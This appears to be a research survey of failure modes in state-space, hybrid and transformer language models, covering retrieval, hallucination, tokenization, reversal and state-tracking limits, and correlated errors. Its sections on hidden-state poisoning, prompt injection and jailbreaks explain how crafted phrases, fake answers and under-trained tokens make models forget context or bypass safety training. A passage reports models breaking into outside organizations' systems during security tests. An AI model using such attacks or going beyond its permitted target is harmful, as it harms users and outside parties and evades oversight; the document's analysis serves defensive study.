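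### Hybrids and their few attention layers

Attention seems to do nearly all the retrieval in a hybrid. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention layers in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba-Mini-1.6. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0%, and the recurrent layers didn't compensate even with better prompts. When they kept 15% of the attention heads, retrieval remained almost perfect.

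*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar result from the opposite approach. Its hybrid was made from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval and replacing the other 492 with state-space heads. In the finished model, only 5 of those 492 replacements were about as important for retrieval as the attention heads.

This division of labor is efficient, but it means that damaging a few attention heads can remove most of a hybrid's ability to retrieve details, while the rest of the model may seem fine.

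Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can make hybrids worse at retrieval. They fine-tuned HypeNet, a hybrid with up to 9 billion parameters, on worked solutions to math problems. Its reasoning improved, but on one retrieval test with 256,000 tokens, the largest version's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Jet-Nemotron, another hybrid, also got worse at retrieval.

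Their explanation is that each step of a worked solution depends mostly on the step before it, so training adjusts the queries and keys to find nearby tokens, and almost nothing in the data preserves the ability to find distant ones. They prove that the training signal for a pair of tokens fades exponentially with distance, but the proof assumes that each step depends only on the previous one, which isn't true of many real solutions.

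An experiment by Zhou and colleagues provides better evidence than the proof. They restored the matrices that produce queries and keys in the attention layers to their values before fine-tuning, and changed nothing else. In the 5-billion-parameter HypeNet, this raised accuracy on a harder retrieval test from 65.4% to 76.4% and mostly preserved the gains in reasoning. At least part of the damage must therefore have been in those matrices.

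It's less clear that this weakness is specific to hybrids. The proof is about softmax attention, so a pure transformer could have the same problem, though it has more attention layers to fall back on. Also, HypeNet and Jet-Nemotron were converted from transformers, so a hybrid trained from scratch, like Kimi K3, may be more robust.

### Hidden-state poisoning

In an attack called hidden-state poisoning, a short phrase inserted into a document causes a state-space model to forget information it read earlier. Unlike prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to try to take over the model's behavior, the phrase doesn't need to give the model a task. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could forget a safety rule or an access restriction this way, but they tested only whether models could recall facts.

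The attack relies on the geometric decay of the old state $h_t$. If each of $L$ tokens multiplies every part of it by at most $\rho < 1$, at most $\rho^L$ of it remains, or 0.1% after ten tokens with $\rho = 0.5$. If the last token adds an input of size $m$, this input is larger than what remains of the old state once

$$L > \frac{\log(\lVert h_t\rVert/m)}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

For an old state 100 times as large as the new input, and $\rho = 0.5$, seven tokens are enough.

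The argument also holds for Mamba-2, which uses a single multiplier for each head. One small multiplier erases the whole head's state, but the attacker needs small multipliers in many heads at once. Wang and colleagues propose a channel that never decays. This would violate the assumption that every part of the state shrinks, so it might make the attack harder, though this is only an inference from the two proofs.

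The derivation is sound, but it doesn't show that natural phrases have this effect throughout a real model. Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token sequences that almost completely overwrote the state of Mamba's first layer. The state's direction was nearly the same as if those six tokens had been the only input (cosine similarity 0.997). Yet most of the sequences that scored best on this measure harmed Mamba's answers less than ordinary English phrases did. Overwriting the first layer is evidently not enough, so something else must explain much of the harm.

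### The test on Mamba and Pythia

Le Mercier and colleagues built a recall test from 120 abstracts of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. The model read one abstract, then a poisoning phrase or nothing, then up to six other abstracts, and finally answered two true-or-false questions about the first one. The skill score is

$$\text{skill} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.5}{0.5}\right),$$

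so guessing gets 0 and a perfect record gets 1.

Mamba-2.8b's skill score fell from 0.242 without an attack to an average of 0.091 with the seven phrases, a drop of 62%. The score of Pythia-2.8b, its matched transformer, didn't fall on average. Mamba's percentage drop is large partly because the model was barely better than guessing before the attack. Its accuracy fell from 62.1% to 54.5%.

Across all versions of the prompt, Mamba got 61.5% of the questions right without an attack. Five of the seven phrases lowered this by a modest but statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 points. The other two lowered it by less than 2 points, which could have been chance.

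Mamba's forgetting seems to be triggered mainly by text that looks like the end of an exchange, rather than by an instruction to forget. In a larger set of phrases, Le Mercier and colleagues compared two almost identical fake answers. Mamba's score fell by 7.5 points when the fake answer described the earlier text as unsafe and deleted, and still fell by 5.4 points when it described the text as safe and kept. Mamba may have learned from its training data that earlier text matters less after an answer. If so, the architecture allows the forgetting, but training determines what triggers it.

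Some of the information also seems to survive the attack. When Le Mercier and colleagues added a reminder after the other abstracts, telling the model to remember the one with a given title, Mamba's average score under attack rose from 0.091 to 0.165, while its score without an attack rose only from 0.242 to 0.275. If the phrases had completely erased the first abstract, a reminder that contained only its title shouldn't have helped this much. A warning at the beginning to disregard any instruction to forget lowered the score without an attack from 0.242 to 0.192.

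### Is the architecture to blame?

Pythia's score was too close to zero before the attack to fall much. SmolLM3-3B, a stronger, instruction-tuned transformer that Le Mercier and colleagues added, scored 1.000 without an attack and 0.998 on average with one. This rules out the idea that transformers only seem robust because they can't do the task, but SmolLM3-3B's robustness could come from attention or from instruction tuning, which Mamba hadn't had.

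The comparison lacks an instruction-tuned pure Mamba model of similar size. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no open model of this kind, and they acknowledge that they base their claim about architecture on the mechanism rather than on this comparison.

The paper's evidence for how the attacks work inside Mamba also has a problem. The paper reports that they work by increasing the size of the outputs in a group of middle layers, and it gives a correlation of −0.97 between output size in layer 29 and the skill score. But the phrase with the largest output in that layer, 12.06 compared with 9.49 without an attack, was one of the two that barely affected Mamba. Recalculating the correlation for all seven phrases and the clean prompt, using the scores in the paper's main table, gives a value between −0.1 and −0.4, depending on the version of the prompt.

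A decoding error may explain the difference. With that phrase, a simple method of extracting the answer cut off its first letter, so correct answers were counted as wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues found the error and corrected the main results, but the published correlation may still use the old scores. The middle layers could still play some role, because inputs designed to increase the output of layer 29 lowered Mamba's score to 0.117.

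The results for Mamba-2 are weak evidence. Without an attack, the model scored only 0.117, which is 55.8% accuracy on 240 questions and could plausibly be due to chance. Four of the original seven phrases lowered the score and three raised it. An automated search then tried 95 phrases, and 37 of them brought the score to zero. But a score of zero means any accuracy of 50% or less, so a fall to zero can be a drop of only about 6 percentage points in accuracy.

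### Do hybrids inherit the problem?

Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters, and seven in eight of its sequence-mixing layers are Mamba layers. None of the seven phrases brought its score below 0.992. Its attention layers can reach the first abstract, so the model can recover even if the phrases overwrite its recurrent states. The task may also have been too easy to reveal a small effect in a model of this size.

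An automated search did find one input that brought Jamba's score to zero. The input contained a special marker that normally ends a document. It also brought the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, to zero, but three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that this is probably a mixed failure and not specific to recurrent states. They also identify Mamba's zero score on the marker alone as a decoding error, but don't report checking whether the same error caused Jamba's and Pythia's zero scores.

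Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored 0.892 without an attack. Six of the seven phrases raised its score to between 0.900 and 1.000, and the other lowered it to 0.683. Le Mercier and colleagues didn't search for phrases aimed at Nemotron, so a stronger attack may exist.

The best evidence against hybrids comes from a prompt-injection benchmark. The table shows the average attack score for different kinds of text placed before the attacker's instruction. Higher scores mean more successful attacks.

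| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| An order to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| A fake answer | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined prefix raised Jamba's score by 0.253 and the smaller Llama's by 0.107, but lowered the larger Llama's by 0.107. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as evidence that the prefix poisons Jamba's Mamba layers and makes the injected instruction more effective.

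The separate rows make this less convincing. A fake answer, the kind of text that did the most harm to Mamba, multiplied Jamba's attack score by 1.455 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's by 1.463, although that Llama has no recurrent state to poison. Jamba's increase was larger in absolute terms (0.223 compared with 0.126), but the ratios give no sign of a special weakness. The larger Llama did well against the combined prefix because the order to ignore earlier text backfired, as Le Mercier and colleagues recognize.

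The two Llama models differ from each other about as much as they differ from Jamba. A fake answer slightly lowered the smaller model's score and raised the larger model's by nearly half. Because the comparison includes only one hybrid and two transformers, all trained differently, it's impossible to tell how much of Jamba's vulnerability comes from its architecture. The scores also varied a lot between tasks, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.18.

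Hidden-state poisoning is therefore a plausible weakness of pure state-space models. The derivation is sound, though the measured effect is modest. There is much less evidence that it affects hybrids, which are the models companies use. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

### A detector for poisoned text

In *CLASP*, the same three researchers (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) present a detector that runs each document through a small Mamba model before another system reads it. A separate classifier uses the outputs of 26 of the Mamba model's layers to judge whether each token is malicious. The detector flags a document as poisoned if at least one token scores above a threshold.

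The test of CLASP, a detector for poisoned documents, used 2,483 résumés, 15 poisoning phrases and 15 harmless phrases with a similar structure. The F1 score combines the share of flagged documents that were poisoned with the share of poisoned documents that were flagged. CLASP scored 99.3% when its classifier had seen the same phrases in training, though in different résumés. It scored 96.9% when one phrase was new, and an average of 91.6% when a whole group of similar phrases was new.

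In the hardest of these groups, the score was 82.2%. The detector missed about 17% of the poisoned résumés, and about 18% of the résumés it flagged were clean. These numbers may also overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because each test used the cutoff that gave the best F1 score, and someone facing a new attack wouldn't know that cutoff.

All the tests used résumés, and Le Mercier and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about CLASP and tries to evade it. CLASP's common mistakes involved semicolons, dashes and the word "I", so an employer who automatically rejected flagged résumés could penalize applicants for their writing style. The researchers recommend that a person review anything CLASP flags. Speed could also be a problem. At 1,032 tokens per second, CLASP takes a little over a second to check an average résumé, but about 16 minutes to check a text of a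 million tokens, the kind of input that makes hybrids attractive.

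## Which weaknesses appear whatever the architecture?

Replacing attention can only fix a weakness that attention causes. Several of the best-known failures of language models have other causes, such as the way software feeds text to a model, the tokenizer, or the scores that developers train for. A state-space model that shares these features should fail in much the same way, though researchers have checked this for only some of the failures.

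### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model reads for a task, and the model follows it. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize an email, and the email tells the assistant to forward the user's other messages. The request and the email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The model computes $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and this expression has no term for who wrote which part of $x_{<i}$.

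Attention computes keys and values in the same way for the user's words and the attacker's, and Mamba applies the same update rule to both. Chat software puts markers around each part of the input, but these are tokens too, and the model learns to respect them only through training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of robust privilege levels within the input as an open problem. With either architecture, a developer could give the model a separate signal for the source of each token, but the model would still have to learn to obey it.

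Most of the evidence comes from transformers. Le Mercier and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a fake answer combined with an order to ignore earlier text badly disrupted several transformers, including GPT-4, and defensive prompts helped only a little. They describe the effect on state-space models as largely unexplored. In their own injection test, they found that Jamba, a hybrid of the two, is also vulnerable, but they didn't test a pure state-space model.

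### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The model can give the answer because it learned the content in pre-training, and safety training mostly teaches it when to withhold it. But developers can train on only a limited set of harmful requests. A request in a rare language, or one split into harmless-looking parts, may differ too much from those examples to trigger a refusal.

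Developers can add successful attacks to the training data, but Anwar and colleagues warn that this may align the model only superficially if the training is based just on its outputs. The model might learn to refuse those wordings without learning what they have in common.

This explanation doesn't involve attention, so it should apply to any model that learns in these two stages. However, it is an argument about training, not the result of a matched comparison. That comparison would require giving a transformer and a state-space model the same safety training and then attacking both.

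### Why models make things up

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain hallucination partly by pre-training and partly by post-training, and neither part of the explanation relies on the transformer or on next-word prediction.

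The first part compares generating true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements from the training distribution and random errors, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The probability that the model generates an error is then

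$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the training text and the model's own text land above the threshold.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$. The classifier can also reject valid statements. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Each valid one has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together the valid ones make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, and the other low-probability statements it generates must be errors.

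A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

Training tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss. This is true of any model flexible enough to make this adjustment, which should include Mamba as well as transformers.

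Some facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. For these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pre-training should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound is lower because the theorem subtracts a few terms. The largest is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but only 1.5 with 100 million.

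An architecture can add errors of its own. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time if "She" and "He" are equally common. A state-space model similarly can't use a detail that its state has lost.

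The second part of the explanation is about exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit. They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold $t$ in the question. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

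$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs nine points.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that hallucination comes from the nature of generative language models, and that better incentives would not ground a model in facts. This criticism overlooks the first part of Kalai and colleagues' argument, which predicts that a model will make errors even before anyone grades it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the better point that Kalai and colleagues' analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them experimentally, so it is unclear how much a new scoring rule would help.

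### Do models without attention hallucinate less?

The theory predicts that state-space models will hallucinate, but not whether they will do so as often as transformers. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers with recurrent and hybrid models on 20 tasks. Neither group hallucinated more overall, but they differed greatly on individual tasks.

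The PopQA task tests knowledge of obscure facts. Falcon-Mamba scored 0.7 and Jamba 0.4, while Falcon and Mixtral, transformers of similar size, scored 17.5 and 31.9. The recurrent models did better on MemoTrap, which tests whether a model can follow an instruction to give a well-known proverb an unusual ending. Falcon-Mamba scored 58.8 there, and Falcon scored 38.9. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models memorize less and rely more on the prompt.

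The near-zero scores on PopQA look suspicious because Falcon-Mamba did better than Falcon on average across the tests of factual questions without a document. It may have known some of the answers but phrased them in ways the exact-match scoring didn't accept. Falcon-Mamba and Falcon also had different training data, and Mamba and Pythia, which had the same data, didn't show these differences. Huang and colleagues think Mamba and Pythia had too little training for the differences to emerge, but the best-matched pair still doesn't support the explanation.

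They then ran a more controlled experiment on Llama 3 8B. In some versions they replaced a quarter or half of the attention layers with Mamba layers, and in others they reset the same share to random values. They retrained these layers on the same text, then instruction-tuned all the modified versions on the same data. The original model's instruction tuning used different data. Faithfulness here means sticking to the given text or instructions, and factuality means getting facts right.

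| Version of Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness before tuning | Faithfulness after | Factuality before tuning | Factuality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| 25% of attention layers reset | 31.4 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| 50% of attention layers reset | 30.3 | 34.8 | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

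Before tuning, the versions with Mamba layers were about four points more faithful. Tuning helped the all-attention versions much more, which shrank the gap to less than half a point. Factuality never differed by more than 1.5 points. In this experiment, the architecture affected how much the model gained from tuning but had little effect on how much it hallucinated afterward. The experiment covers only one base model, and none of the modified versions scored as well as the original.

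The result could also matter for jailbreaks. Safety training is another kind of fine-tuning, so recurrent layers might respond to it differently, but Huang and colleagues didn't test refusals.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some models produce garbled or unrelated text when a prompt contains a particular rare token, such as part of a username. The cause is a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, often from a different collection of text. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token even if it rarely appears in the text the model later trains on.

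In many models, training adjusts a token's input vector only on texts that contain the token. If there are none, the vector stays near its random starting value or shrinks toward zero. The first layer therefore receives a meaningless vector for that token, whether or not the model uses attention to move information between positions.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for under-trained tokens in 24 models. They picked the most suspicious 2% or so of each vocabulary and tested whether the model could repeat each token when asked. A token failed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Every model had some failures, typically 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary.

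Three of the models used the same tokenizer, built from a dataset called the Pile. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, which were also trained on the Pile, failed on 10 and 14 of the 993 tokens tested. OLMo, which was trained on other data, failed on 178. All three are transformers, so architecture can't explain the difference.

A single document can create a bad token. Land and Bartolo traced several bad tokens in StarCoder2, a coding model, to one file demonstrating very long variable names in Java, and another token to a list of solutions for a word game.

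Jamba, the only hybrid in the study, failed on 6 of 1,280 tokens. It often gave tokens a probability unusually close to one. Land and Bartolo think this may be an effect of its architecture, but its tokenizer may also have been a good match for its training data. They didn't test a pure state-space model such as Mamba, but Mamba has the same training data and tokenizer as Pythia, so it probably has a similarly small number of bad tokens.

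Attackers can also use these tokens to get around safety training, because they fall outside the inputs the model has learned to handle. Land and Bartolo's remedies concern the data. They advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data and to check for untrained tokens after a small test run.

The tokenizer also makes letters hard to count. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word one letter at a time and correctly counted one D.

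### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. In their example, a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" won't automatically be able to say who the first woman in space was. It may be no more likely to give her name than a random one.

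The training objective offers a simple explanation. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a model that reads from left to right learns to predict the description from the name when a sentence gives the name first. The loss for that sentence has no term that rewards predicting the name from the description. Web text usually contains famous facts in both orders, so the failure is more common with obscure ones.

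*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) derives the same effect for a one-layer transformer and a simpler model. Training strengthens the weights that lead from A to B but not those that lead from B to A. The failure doesn't occur when the fact is in the prompt, because the model can then look it up.

If the training objective causes the reversal curse, a transformer trained with a different objective should suffer less from it. Text-diffusion models, most of which are transformers, do suffer less. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) instead trains a model on text in both directions, which also helps.

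*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* argues that the reversal curse arises because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently, depending on its role in a sentence, and mix up different concepts. It presents a model design that overcomes the curse without adding reversed data or changing the left-to-right mask. So the training objective may not be the whole cause, and changing the model's internal representations could also fix the problem.

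Neither side offers a matched test of whether Mamba can reverse facts it has learned. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) found that Mamba struggles to match a sequence with its reverse, but that synthetic task puts all the information in the prompt, so it doesn't test recall of learned facts. A Mamba model trained from left to right should have trouble reversing facts for the same reason a transformer does, but this is only a prediction.

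Direct evidence links another failure to the training objective. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple planning task that both a transformer and Mamba failed to learn. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. If a text gives most of a route, for example, a model can learn to continue from the last step without learning to choose the first turn. Training the model to predict several tokens in advance seemed to solve the problem, though Bachmann and Nagarajan call this evidence preliminary.

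### A limit on step-by-step computation

Transformers and Mamba also share a limit that does come from their architectures. Both have a fixed number of layers, and theorists have shown that this restricts what the models can compute before producing the next token.

The theory uses circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The circuit can have more gates for longer inputs, but its depth can't increase.

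Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved the same for Mamba and S4, an earlier state-space model. The recurrence in both models multiplies each earlier input by the matrices of all the tokens after it. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them means multiplying lists of ordinary numbers, which a threshold circuit can do at a fixed depth however long the input is. S4 uses the same matrix at every position, so it needs only a matrix power, which is also in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the model stores numbers with limited precision.

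Suppose five boxes contain A, B, C, D and E, and a model is given a list of swaps. Swapping the contents of boxes 1 and 3 gives C, B, A, D, E. Swapping boxes 3 and 5 then gives C, B, E, D, A. If the two swaps come in the opposite order, the result is E, B, A, D, C. The model must take the order of the swaps into account to work out where each letter ends up. Tracking a light switch is much easier, because only the number of flips matters and many gates can count them in parallel.

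Tracking permutations of five or more objects is complete for a class called NC¹, in which a circuit's depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking problem in this class can therefore be turned into a permutation problem. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer or Mamba with a fixed number of layers can track the five boxes through every list of swaps, however long.

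The same difficulty arises when a model must evaluate computer code or follow a chess game from a list of each move's starting and ending squares. The difficulty depends on how the task is presented, though, and Merrill and colleagues note that the format of one published test of tracking objects in a story avoids the hard case.

They also trained small models on a version of the permutation problem and recorded how many layers each design needed for over 90% accuracy. One layer of an ordinary recurrent network was enough for every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The two state-space models often needed fewer layers than the transformer and never more, so they may have a practical advantage despite the same theoretical limit. All three also needed extra layers for an easier problem that is in TC⁰, which suggests that the theory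 doesn't explain all of their difficulty.

### Which designs escape

An ordinary recurrent network, such as an LSTM, avoids this weakness because it applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, which also makes it slow to train. Merrill and colleagues found that a linear recurrent network can avoid it too if each token determines a full matrix, instead of a diagonal one, for updating its state. A single layer of this kind learned the permutation problem.

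A small example shows why the diagonal matters. Swapping two numbers requires the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whereas a diagonal matrix can only scale each number where it is. With full matrices, the memory can be tiny. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), a linear recurrence can track $n$ objects with a state of $n-1$ numbers, which is four for the five boxes. This works only if the swaps are certain. If the model has to keep a probability for every possible arrangement, it needs 120 numbers for five objects and over 3.6 million for ten.

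The proof for Mamba doesn't cover Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layers in several hybrids of 2026, because their updates aren't diagonal. Suppose the memory is the row (3, 5), nothing decays, the new value is 0 and the key is (0.71, −0.71). With a correction strength of $\beta = 2$, the update swaps the two numbers, giving (5, 3). With $\beta = 1$ it gives (4, 4), and the original order is lost. So these layers can swap two numbers in one step only if their developers allow $\beta$ to go above 1.

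A model of any architecture can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. The theorems apply to one pass through the network, but the model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so the number of steps in the computation grows with the length of the answer. If it writes down the arrangement of the boxes after each swap, it can work out the next arrangement from only the last one and one more swap.

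Writing out the steps takes time, and mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each swap right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 swaps without an error. A model that doesn't write out the steps, for example because it has to answer immediately to keep a service fast, is still subject to the limit.

### Break-ins during security tests

A common cause can also lie outside the model. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had entered the systems of outside organizations during security tests. The reported causes included misconfigured tests and a shared testing partner.

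In such a test, the model's task is typically to break into a practice target. If the test network is accidentally connected to the internet, a model that is only trying to complete its task can end up in a real company's system. Any model with the necessary skills could do this, whatever its architecture. If one partner prepares tests for several developers, one mistake in the setup can affect all of their models.

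If three companies shared a partner or a faulty setup, similar incidents at those companies are not fully independent evidence of a flaw in their models. The models' training may still have contributed, since a more cautious model might stop when it notices signs that a target is real.

The case does not show whether architecture mattered, because that would require running the same faulty test on models that differ only in their layers. But cutting the test network off from the internet would protect outside organizations whether the model was a transformer or a state-space model.

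## Do models with different architectures make the same mistakes?

Language models give the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict, even when they come from different companies. It's much less certain how much of this is due to architecture, because nearly all the models in the large surveys are transformers. The few comparisons that include Mamba suggest that it makes somewhat different mistakes. But the models in those comparisons also differed in other ways, and the best-controlled experiment measured predictions, not mistakes.

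### Failing together or giving the same wrong answer

Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions and each gets 20 wrong. If they miss questions independently of each other, the correlation between their errors is 0, and they will both be wrong on about four questions. If they choose the same wrong option on all of those, their rate of agreement when both err is 100%. Now suppose they are wrong on exactly the same 20 questions but never choose the same wrong option. The correlation between their errors is 1, and their rate of agreement when both err is 0%.

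Error correlation matters most when one model is a backup for another, because the backup doesn't help when both fail. When models vote or check each other's work, agreement on wrong answers matters more, because two different wrong answers at least show that there is an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency:

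$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so an observed share of 82% gives $k = 0$. If two models have the same error rate, $k$ equals the correlation $\rho$ between their failures. Neither $k$ nor $\rho$ depends on which wrong answer each model gives.

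Measures of representational similarity instead compare what happens inside two networks, such as the activations of their layers on the same text. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. But two models can also give the same wrong answer for different reasons, for example because one learned a false claim in training and the other lost a detail from the prompt.

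None of these measures can separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training data by itself.

### Surveys of existing models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The models came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 12.7%, since most questions had ten options. Every pair of models agreed more often than that. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

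Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has nine wrong options, and any model that gets it wrong picks the most plausible one 60% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Two models that both get it wrong would then agree 38% of the time even if they chose independently. Much of the 42.3% could therefore come from a few plausible wrong options, which might mislead people too.

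Some pairs of models agree too closely for that explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models, but agreement this close suggests a common origin.

They then estimated which features of a pair of models predict how often the two agree. Two models of average accuracy on the Hugging Face leaderboard, from different companies and with different architecture labels, are predicted to agree 39.8% of the time when both err. Sharing an architecture label adds 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a company adds 6.6. Models of similar size also agreed more often. Whether a model was a mixture of experts made almost no difference. Together, these features explained about a third of the variation between pairs.

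Accuracy could matter more than the architecture label. If both models are one standard deviation above the average accuracy, the predicted agreement rises by 5 points, and if both are two standard deviations above it, by about 14 points. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that better models will catch each other's mistakes. But part of the rise could be due to errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, all models that give the right answer are marked wrong and appear to make the same mistake.

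### What the architecture label measures

The label in this survey is the name of the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Nearly all these classes are transformers that differ only in details, so differences in the label rarely reflect a choice between attention and a state-space model.

It often indicates a common ancestor instead. The list contains dozens of modified versions of Qwen2.5 that different people uploaded. These versions started from the same trained weights, so their shared mistakes aren't surprising. The company variable probably misses this connection because the uploaders are different. Kim and colleagues say that their selection of models allowed them to analyze the effect of a shared base model.

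The label isn't a reliable guide to ancestry either. Falcon3, Yi and an older DeepSeek model are all labeled Llama, though they come from unrelated developers. Related models can also have different labels. The chat version of InternLM2.5-20B has its own label, but a version that someone converted to Llama's format is labeled Llama.

The label reflects both a model's design and its ancestry, so the 7.6 points can't be attributed to either alone. They also don't measure the effect of replacing attention, because only one of the 349 models, Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct, is identifiable as a state-space model. It appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs and never shares a label with its partner, so removing it would hardly change the estimate.

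HELM's list includes three versions of Jamba, a hybrid. But many developers on HELM don't disclose their models' designs, so Kim and colleagues didn't include architecture as a variable for the HELM models or report the hybrids separately.

### A Mamba model and its transformer sibling

Goel and colleagues looked at Mamba separately. They used their own measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which extends error consistency by including the probability each model assigns to each possible answer.

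For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option and add up these products over all the options. The result is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. For questions with $m$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1},$$

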